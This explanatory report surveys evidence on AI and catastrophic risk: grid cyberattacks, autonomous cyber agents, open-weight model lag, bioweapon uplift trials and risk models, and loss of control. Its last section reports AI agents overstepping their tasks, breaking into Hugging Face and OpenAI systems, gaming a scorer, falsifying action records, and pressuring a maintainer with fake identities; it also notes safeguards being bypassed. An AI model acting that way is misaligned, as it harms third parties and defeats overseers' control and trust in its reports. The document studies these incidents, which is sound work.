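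A hypothetical example shows why coordination is difficult. Suppose attackers need to disable 50 sites and have a 90% chance of success at each. If they attack exactly 50, the chance that every attack succeeds is 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). Attacking 60 sites to allow for failures raises the chance of disabling at least 50 to about 97%, but each extra site increases the risk that somebody notices the preparations. If there is a 2% chance of discovery at each site, and one discovery alerts the whole industry, the chance of staying hidden at all 60 is 30%. Better hacking skills would raise the chance of success at each site but would not necessarily lower the chance of discovery.

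GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards aimed specifically at grid attacks. An AI system that let low-skilled people black out a third of the country would probably already pose more serious dangers in other domains. The most capable states may be able to mount such an attack without AI, and fear of retaliation or escalation restrains them outside wartime. It is therefore unclear how making the attack easier for them would affect the risk.

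That reasoning is persuasive for deciding when to impose safeguards, but it is less reassuring about the danger itself. Fear of retaliation is weakest during a war, when a state might want to use an attack it had prepared in peacetime. A government planning for war therefore still needs to know whether AI would let more states prepare such attacks.

GovAI thinks that $10 billion grid attacks look qualitatively easier and may make more useful thresholds. The North American blackout of August 2003, which was not caused by an attack, cost the US an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. It cut power to about 50 million people, most of whom had it back within two days. To do that much damage, an attacker would have to start a cascade but would not have to keep the power off for a week. The attack would still cause roughly a thousand times more disruption than the Ukrainian attack did. A model could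 show warning signs of enabling this smaller scenario earlier, when safeguards could still prevent something worse.

### Agents that run whole campaigns

AI could weaken the limit that GovAI identified if it took over the coordination. Researchers have therefore begun to study highly autonomous cyber agents, which are hypothetical AI systems that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. A criminal gang might run 100 copies of such an agent even if it could never recruit 100 specialists.

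To carry out a catastrophic cyberattack, an AI agent would need more than hacking skill. It would also have to keep its own computers running, pay for them, coordinate its copies, avoid discovery and recover when defenders cut it off. A human operator could do some of this, though each intervention might leave evidence of who was responsible. Cyber ranges test almost none of these other abilities. Zero Energy shows sustained work against one network, and the ARTEX campaigns show shallow attempts against thousands. Neither amounts to a coordinated attack on many well-defended targets.

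Extrapolation gives a very rough idea of when such agents might appear. AISI has found that the length of cyber task that models can reliably complete alone doubles about every five months, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. An earlier estimate was eight months. Suppose a serious campaign takes 1,000 hours of skilled work, or about six months for one person. Starting from the 20-hour attack that a model first completed in April 2026, it would take between five and six doublings to get there:

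log₂(1,000 ÷ 20) ≈ 5.6

Models would reach 1,000-hour tasks in the second half of 2028 if task length doubles every five months, or around the start of 2030 if it doubles every eight. The AI Security Institute says the doubling has sped up and recent models exceeded its earlier trends, which points towards the earlier date or sooner. But task length is a poor measure of the missing abilities, because a model that can work on a problem for 1,000 hours may still be detected in the first ten.

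Criminal groups and less capable states might gain the most from such agents, since they would acquire skills that only the best intelligence agencies have now. Powerful states have more reason for restraint, but their use of agents carries a different danger. If agents made it easier to probe an adversary's military networks, governments might do it more often, and an intrusion could accidentally affect systems that control nuclear weapons. The adversary could mistake that for the start of an attack and have little time to find out otherwise, so a catastrophe could follow even if the agent never damaged infrastructure such as power stations.

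### Attackers and defenders

Those who expect AI to favour attackers have a strong argument based on time. When a software supplier issues a security update, attackers can study it to find the flaw it repairs, then target everyone who has not installed it. For a particular flaw:

Days exposed = days to install the update − days attackers need to build a working attack

If an organisation takes 30 days to install an update and attackers need ten days to build an attack, the organisation is exposed for 20 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure rises to 29 days. The organisation would then have to install the update within 21 days to bring the exposure back to 20 days, and within one day to avoid it. The NCSC therefore advises organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days, on systems that must stay connected to the internet.

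Legacy systems (old systems still in use) are worse. If the supplier no longer issues updates, they remain exposed for as long as they are used. The NCSC wants organisations to replace or disconnect any internet-facing system that they cannot scan, update or monitor, and to assume until then that attackers may already be inside. A company can easily disconnect an abandoned website, but a hospital or water utility may need its old system to keep its service running.

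Defenders can often use the same models before attackers do. A developer that uses them to search its code before release can remove flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* suggests this use, and Paul Chichester of the UK's NCSC says that government teams are finding vulnerabilities that would once have taken weeks or months to find. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes tests of models on the institute's own systems. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint work with the NCSC, including ways to make systems harder to attack.

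Over many years, this could favour defence. A program contains a limited number of serious flaws, and once users install a fix for one, attackers have to find another. The argument fails if developers add new flaws faster than they remove old ones, which could happen if they use AI to write much more code without checking it properly.

AISI's review missed the configuration mistake in Zero Energy, but the models found and used it. An attacker could do the same to a company whose specialists had approved its network. However, the company could also have run a similar test itself for a few hundred dollars, if it had access to the model and staff who could act on the results.

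The balance between attackers and defenders therefore depends on the organisation. A large software company has its own source code, skilled staff and early access to new models, so it may well become safer. A regional utility that buys its software and employs two technicians will probably be in more danger for years. This difference matters for catastrophic risk because attackers targeting dozens or hundreds of sites can choose mainly those that have fallen behind.

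Detection can help organisations that cannot update quickly. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, Haigh expects attacks by the newest models to be detectable, but says detection is useful only if defenders react in time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed, an intrusion that began at six in the evening would be over by about half past nine the next morning, so a company whose security staff work office hours might read the alerts too late.

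### How a frontier capability spreads

Early access gives defenders a head start, which shrinks as the capability spreads. At first one company has the model and controls who uses it. Competitors then catch up, and prices fall. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy for about 60% less than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had only begun releasing in September. Eventually an open-weight model reaches a similar level, and anyone can remove its safeguards. Someone may then build it into a tool like ARTEX, so that users no longer need to know how to direct the model.

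AISI's July 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, estimates how many months open-weight models trail closed ones. AISI tested two leading open-weight models on its cyber ranges and on 70 short tasks, from exercises for people with little security knowledge to problems for experts with ten years' experience. It then found closed models with similar scores and counted the months between their release dates and those of the open-weight models.

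GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the cyber ranges, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

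The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length attempt at a range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was also the weakest on The Last Ones, but a criminal who wants to try many easy targets may prefer it. Safeguards hardly hindered the attempts. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but it usually complied when AISI asked again.

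The estimate rests on two models, and the upper figure comes from a small number of ranges. AISI did not try to get the most out of the open-weight models, so they may have been closer to the frontier than their scores suggest. The figures cover only cyber skills. The most important limit is that the estimate compares open-weight models with closed models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances AISI had seen. AISI warns that the past lag does not predict how soon open-weight models will match those advances.

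How far Kimi K3, a Chinese model released later in July, trails the frontier depends on the measure. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after AISI reported the first completion by any model. But on average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a separate test of writing web browser exploits, it achieved the most serious outcome in none of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. UK AISI and CAISI judged it significantly less capable than frontier models. Since occasional success may be enough for an attacker, defenders should take the three-month lag seriously, even though open-weight models take longer to become equally reliable.

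Haigh uses a lag of four to six months and expects open-weight models with cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Counting AISI's slightly wider range from the releases of the two Astra models in September and November 2026 gives January to June 2027. Either forecast could be too early if the Astra models' advance is unusually hard to copy.

With a four-month head start, a software supplier can search its most important products with a restricted model, and a well-run company can install the resulting updates. But replacing a hospital's old equipment or a utility's control system can take years, so the doubts in the worm survey about such a head start were probably justified for these organisations. Early access would help them more if governments also paid to disconnect or isolate the systems that nobody can repair in time.

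## Biological and chemical weapons

Investigators can study thousands of AI-assisted cyberattacks, but they have almost no record of biological weapons being used. Biological terrorism has been very rare, even without AI. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019, five of them from the anthrax letters posted in the US in 2001. No terrorist is known to have started an epidemic.

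Waiting for incidents would teach people very little about the risk. Righetti estimates the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15% without new AI capabilities, and at about 1% if AI passes certain thresholds. At either rate, a decade would most likely pass without such an epidemic.

Researchers assess the risk indirectly. They test AI models' knowledge, compare the scores with those of human experts, watch novices work in a laboratory with and without AI, and feed the results into risk models. Each step comes closer to measuring the harm but needs more assumptions.

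The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that some experts at one of its meetings thought general-purpose models could give more people, including malicious ones, biological knowledge and help with solving problems. Others were more concerned about specialised design tools, which may increase what sophisticated actors can do. A trial with novices can provide evidence about the first concern but not the second.

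### Tests of knowledge and comparison with experts

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes two private tests of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook them in biology in early 2024 and in chemistry later that year. By late 2025 the best model's biology score was about 60% higher than the experts', which works out to a score of roughly 61% (0.38 × 1.6).

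Models did even better at working out why an experiment had failed. Experts scored 44% on such questions in biology, and the best models scored almost 90% higher in relative terms. In mid-2025, a model also beat experts on two of three sets of tasks that involved diagnosing problems from photographs.

These results are good evidence that models can supply knowledge that used to take years of training, but weaker evidence about what a beginner could do with it. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The comparison with experts also depends on who took the test, since someone with a PhD in one branch of biology may know little about another. In a real laboratory, a scientist who is stuck can also ask a colleague.

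In a test closer to real use, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the success rates differed by a factor smaller than 4.7. For example, the success rates could have been 20% in the internet group and 54% in the AI group, or 5% and 20%.

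AISI scored the instructions with a ten-point marking scheme and confirmed in a laboratory that some of the AI-written ones worked. But the person who followed them there may have been trained, and a workable plan does not give a beginner the skill to carry it out.

### STREAM and the reporting of tests

Outsiders can judge a test result only if they know how the testers obtained it. AI developers publish many results in the reports that accompany new models, but often leave out basic details. For example, OpenAI changed a published biology test from multiple-choice to open-ended questions for its o3 model. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers cannot compare the new score with earlier ones without knowing exactly what changed.

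McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The criteria fall into six groups:

- Threat relevance: which danger does the test concern, and what score would suggest that the model is or is not capable of contributing to it?
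- Construction and grading: how many questions are there, and who or what marks the answers?
- Elicitation: which version of the model did the developer test, were its safeguards on, and how did the testers try to draw out its full ability?
- Model performance: how much did scores vary, and how many times did the testers run the test?
- Baseline: how well did people do, and who were they?
- Interpretation: what did the developer conclude, what result would have changed its mind, and how long did it have to consider the evidence before release?

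It matters whether a model was tested with its safeguards on, because a model that refuses to answer will score badly even if it knows the answers. If its developer reports only that score, the model will look less capable than it would be for someone who had bypassed the refusals.

Because full publication could also help an attacker, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as AISI, and publish a statement from that body instead. They started with chemistry and biology partly because there seems to be more agreement about dangerous levels of capability in these fields than in many others.

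STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer could get full marks for describing an easy and irrelevant set of questions. An expert reading the description could at least see the problem, which is difficult when a report gives only a percentage and a reassuring conclusion.

### Novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with practical work is a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then offered, without the filters that normally block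 dangerous biological answers.

Participants attempted five tasks that together imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions for doing the work. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

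Other results were more favourable to AI. In the core task of growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (*P* = 0.059, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided some tasks into smaller steps, and for 21 of the 22 steps, more of the AI group than of the internet group reached that step.

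After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI modestly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, which is another reason for caution.

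The trial was too small for such a difficult sequence. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is therefore poor evidence that AI gave no help, but better evidence against a very large effect. A rough calculation from the nine successes puts the upper limit of AI's advantage on the core sequence at about seven percentage points.

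The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. Even success in the trial would not have meant that someone could make a weapon. However, a determined person could work for longer than eight weeks, and the models used in the trial are now well over a year old.

AISI reports a more positive result from its own laboratory studies, which found that novices with access to a language model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" (a wet lab is for practical work with liquids and living material). The table compares the published details.

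| | Hong and colleagues | AISI's writing study | AISI's laboratory studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Three core laboratory tasks | Write feasible instructions | "Hard" laboratory tasks, not described |
| Models | Named models from mid-2025 | "Frontier models" | Not named |
| Comparison group | Internet only | Internet only | None reported |
| Main result | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | 4.7 times the odds with AI | Some novices succeeded |
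| Did people who used AI more do better? | No clear link | Not reported | Yes |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each team measured. In the study by Hong and colleagues, more than two-thirds of the novices in the AI group managed to grow the cells, as did more than half of those in the internet group. The AI group's result alone would also have supported the claim that novices succeed at a hard laboratory task with AI. AISI's laboratory studies had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the success in them was due to AI.

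The models may also have differed. For example, a model that was better at reading photographs could be much more helpful to a beginner looking at a dish of cells. The tasks also suited AI to different degrees. In the Hong trial, the models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often made mistakes in a core task that required analysing genetic sequences. AISI's tasks may have been more like growing cells than analysing sequences.

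The two groups' findings on heavier use are harder to reconcile. AISI found that people who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed, while Hong and colleagues found no clear link in the only task that enough people completed to test for one. Their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate link. AISI's finding could also reflect motivation, since keen participants probably ask more questions and practise more. Researchers could separate the effect of use from that of motivation by randomly assigning people to different amounts of training in using a model.

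### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* tries to link such results to actual danger. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

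Most participants did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached another of the capabilities in the survey.

A later survey, conducted after o3 had matched the virologists, gives a reason to doubt that the risk is now 1.5%. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the result of the Hong trial. Their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions, but the experts in the first may have expected a model with such a high score to be more useful in practice than o3 turned out to be.

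The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%, although there were only 17 of them.

Forecasters had therefore underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated how much AI would help a novice. This suggests that they expected test scores and practical help to be more closely connected than they were in the trial.

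Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked about a hypothetical new trial with success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%. This hypothetical fivefold gain in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk, presumably because an attacker faces many obstacles that the trial left out. The forecasters expected a much smaller gain, predicting that 7% of an AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

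Experts in the first survey also considered safeguards. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept frontier models closed and protected them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. Together these measures would remove almost 90% of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points).

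That estimate depends on how well the safeguards work. AISI has bypassed the safeguards of every system it has tested, although the effort required is growing. Its experts needed ten minutes to bypass one model's safeguards against biological requests, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, probably reached the general level of the models in the Hong trial by the spring of 2026, since AISI put their lag at four to eight months. Checks on DNA orders still apply whichever model a person has used.

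### From laboratory skill to expected deaths

Righetti combines evidence of this kind in a model of epidemics caused deliberately by one to five people, with an epidemic defined as one that kills more than 10,000 people. The model leaves out states, larger groups and diseases that do not spread from person to person.

It applies the general method of multiplying actors, ability, willingness and damage, with six factors:

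Expected yearly deaths = people × laboratory success × operational success × willingness × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Operational success means that someone who could do the laboratory work in ideal conditions could also obtain what they need and avoid being stopped. Righetti then supposes that AI passes two thresholds. In one trial, it raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months. In another, it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges considers satisfactory.

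The table shows Righetti's central estimates before and after this change. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Willing to try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
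| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.59% → 1.17% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

Righetti assumes that about one attack in five would become an epidemic. Adding up the last row and multiplying by 20% gives a yearly chance of about 0.16% before the change and 1.1% after it. Righetti's simulations, which allow for uncertainty in each factor, give 0.15% and about 1.0%. Most of the risk comes from the small number of people with PhDs before the change, but from graduates afterwards, because there are so many more of them.

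Righetti assumes that the people AI newly enables would be less able on average than those who could already do the laboratory work, and that this roughly cancels out the benefit of better attack plans. Righetti therefore does not raise the operational success rate.

The ten-point rise among graduates explains only part of the increase. On its own, it would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to about 0.47%. Better laboratory success among PhDs and other people brings the figure to 0.68%. The rest comes from assuming that graduates and other people become twice as willing to try once they know that AI improves their chances. This assumption is plausible but untested, and without it the increase would be only a little over half as large.

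Righetti estimates that the change would cause 12,000 more expected deaths a year. The number of deaths per epidemic that this implies is:

12,000 ÷ (0.0100 − 0.0015) ≈ 1.4 million

This is lower than the central estimate Righetti lists, which is 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. The headline totals are probably medians of the simulated results, and the median of a product can differ from the product of the central estimates. With 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the same rise in probability would mean about 21,000 more deaths a year. If the headline totals are medians, the average would be higher still, because a few simulated epidemics kill far more people than the typical one.

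Deaths per epidemic are nevertheless among the better-supported factors, since natural epidemics provide a long record. Willingness to attack is among the least supported. Direct evidence consists of a handful of past plots, so Righetti also looked at rates of other rare violence, such as attempts to assassinate US presidents. His estimate for graduates is about one person in 33 million each year, with a range from a tenth of that rate to ten times it. The chance that an attack would become an epidemic is hard to check because he withholds some of his reasoning on security grounds.

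The final ranges are therefore very wide. The yearly chance after the change runs from 0.15% to 13%, and expected deaths from 1,200 to 305,000. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and made their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, and of deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. They had read a draft containing Righetti's numbers, so their rough agreement is less reassuring than if they had not seen them.

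Righetti values the 12,000 lives at about $100 billion a year, using a US government figure of $8.75 million per life. That would be a good reason for targeted safeguards, but only if AI passes the thresholds. The Hong trial, which Righetti co-authored, suggests that the models of mid-2025 had not passed the laboratory threshold, since the advantage on the trial's core sequence was probably below ten points even though the tasks were simplified. That result may not hold for the models of late 2026.

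### Tacit skill, materials and intent

Sceptics think that discussion of AI and biological weapons focuses too much on information. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes a chain of steps in which an attacker who knows a pathogen's genetic sequence must still make, grow, test and spread the pathogen, and the attack fails if any step fails.

Their best-known argument concerns tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. A cook can read that dough should feel elastic and still not know when to stop kneading. Laboratory work similarly depends on steady hands and on knowing what healthy cells look like. The Hong trial gives this argument some support, because participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, and videos can demonstrate a technique better than text can.

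The same trial also weakens the argument that tacit knowledge is a major obstacle. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. One much harder task depended partly on analysing genetic data, where models made mistakes. Better models could correct those mistakes without teaching anyone manual skill. Tacit knowledge is a real obstacle, but it therefore accounts for less of the difficulty than some experts assumed.

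Obtaining materials is another obstacle, because an AI model cannot deliver equipment or biological material, and many DNA suppliers check what customers order. Righetti considers obtaining materials easier than the laboratory work, but experts disagree widely, and some base their estimates on tests that outsiders cannot examine. Stricter checks on orders would help whichever side is right, so the disagreement matters less for policy.

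The sceptics' strongest argument may be that hardly anyone wants to cause an epidemic. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and an infectious disease would also kill the people they claim to represent. Bombs and guns are easier to use. Al-Qaeda and ISIS had their scientists work on weapons that do not spread from person to person, and COVID-19 does not seem to have increased their interest in biological ones.

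Righetti replies that a lone attacker may have no community to protect, and that a few extreme ideologies favour mass death. He adds that difficulty may explain why so few people have tried, in which case past attempts are a poor guide to what would happen if AI made the work easier, and that police may keep some foiled plots secret. These are reasons to think that intent could be more common than the public record suggests, but they do not prove that it is. His model already assumes that intent is extremely rare, and its result is alarming mainly because there are 20 million graduates and an epidemic could kill more than a million people.

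CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that the cost and expertise needed to make biological weapons have been falling sharply for nearly a century. If that is right, AI is adding to a trend that would continue without it. But deaths from biological terrorism remained very low over the last fifty years of that period, so cheaper and easier methods have not been enough to make deadly attacks common.

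### Chemical weapons

The evidence on chemical weapons is much more limited than the evidence on biological weapons. AISI found that models had overtaken people with PhDs on its questions about general chemistry and failed experiments, and that they could write feasible instructions for a chemistry procedure. The published trial by Hong and colleagues and Righetti's risk estimates covered only biology. The chemistry scores don't show how much models would help a beginner, because scores were also high in biology, where the trial found no clear advantage on its main measure.

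Chemical weapons receive less attention mainly because chemicals do not reproduce, whereas an infection can spread from the people first exposed to millions of others. To kill ten times as many people with a chemical, an attacker would generally need much more of it or a way to expose many more people. Matching the 12,000 extra deaths a year in Righetti's estimate would take 120 chemical attacks a year that each killed 100 people. Police and governments would respond long before attacks became that common.

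A single chemical attack may still be more likely than a deliberate epidemic. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried several times to make biological weapons and failed. It then turned to a chemical weapon, which it used to kill more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Righetti cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. The case suggests that a chemical weapon was easier to make, but also that a rich and organised group could kill far fewer people than it intended.

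AI could make chemical attacks more frequent without making them an extreme risk. Suppose, for illustration, that it raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 20 people from 2% to 20%. Expected deaths would rise by fewer than four a year (0.18 × 20), far below the figures for epidemics. A government would still want to prevent a tenfold increase in such attacks. To find out whether AI could cause one, researchers would need to know at which step would-be attackers most often fail and whether AI helps with that step, and an AI's chemistry test scores don't show either.

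## AI agents acting outside their instructions and loss of control

People chose the targets of the ARTEX attacks, but in July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on other software when this happened. Several similar cases came to light over the following months. Some researchers called them loss of control, while others use that term only for something much worse.

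### Degrees of lost control

News reports often treat four different problems as one. Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its bill for online storage.

- An error: the agent misreads a file name and deletes the wrong records.
- An unauthorised action in pursuit of the task: the agent uses a password that nobody gave it to delete records it had no permission to touch. The bill falls, as the company wanted.
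- Persistent pursuit of a goal against the operators: staff tell the agent to stop, and it carries on, hides its work or locks them out.
- An irreversible loss of control: the agent keeps going, and nobody can ever stop it.

Clearer instructions and narrower permissions would prevent many errors and unauthorised actions, but they would help less with an agent that was working against the people who set them.

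This list sorts cases by what the agent does. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort them by their effects. They placed 12 scenarios from earlier writing on two scales: severity, which is how many people the event affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. The damage stays below the level at which the US government treats an event as a national one.
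- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

An agent that defies its operators over something trivial causes only a deviation, while a simple error in software that runs a power grid could cause a bounded loss of control. Stix and colleagues include such malfunctions because they could occur even if developers learned to make AI systems share people's aims.

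The scales are rough. They run from 0 to 100 in arbitrary units and use economic damage as a proxy for the real quantities. The scheme also leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose their say over what happens, because these are so uncertain. This omission is serious because such futures are among the outcomes that people worried about advanced AI describe most often.

Official definitions of loss of control differ even more. The International AI Safety Report's definition covers only cases with no clear path to regaining control, and no such case is known. The definition in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that the loss is permanent. A bill in the US Senate would count any AI system that behaves contrary to its operators' instructions, which probably happens every day.

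### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI and examined more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

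OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 began exchanging messages, and roughly 700 of these took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber safeguards switched off.

The design of the test contributed to the attack. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be completed by the permitted method. Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway, and searched Hugging Face for clues about how it worked. METR concluded that getting past the scorer was a stronger motive than stealing the answers. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information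 for the others.

METR counted 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined it. Most were copies of the same model, read the same messages and took assignments from one another. They were therefore far from independent cases, and the result does not mean that 90% of agents would attack a company if they had the chance. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, which might explain why they followed requests from other agents.

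At least 20% of the agents showed an interest in falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7% falsified them in small trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not people. A company that relies on those records to find out what an agent did would still have reason to worry.

The investigation had limits. METR had so much material that it had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse most of it, and could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the account. METR did not study how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

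It also did not cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell saying that OpenAI lost control of "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". If he is right, the break-in came closer to loss of control than the attack on Hugging Face did, but METR's findings can neither confirm nor refute his claim.

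### AISI's tests of Mythos 5

On 28 July, AISI discovered that agents in one of its own tests had targeted real people and organisations. Its *Incident Report* says AISI had run a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
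| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs, but the rate in ordinary use could be very different. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, allowed open internet access and given the agents no specific rules about what they could do online. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and reused things that earlier ones had left behind. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible. That mistake is only part of the explanation, because agents also took unsanctioned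 actions in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

AISI's follow-up in October examined how Mythos 5 had justified its actions. According to The Indian Express, AISI gave the model a summary of its work, then either let it continue or asked whether the attack would be harmful. The researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. The model would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out, or justify it by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated.

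All the model's mistaken justifications erred in the same direction, and none treated a simulated target as real. Random errors would have gone in both directions, so AISI calls this "motivated reasoning". AISI found similar behaviour in other models, including GPT-6 Astra, but it says a model's written reasoning is not enough to establish what caused its actions.

### Cases from other developers

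Anthropic found four incidents, involving seven runs, in cyber tests that an outside partner had built. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but by mistake they did. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed.

Anthropic at first said its models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After further study, it withdrew that explanation and identified two faults, biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their tasks, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. An internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised the systems as real, but in most reruns it continued the attack.

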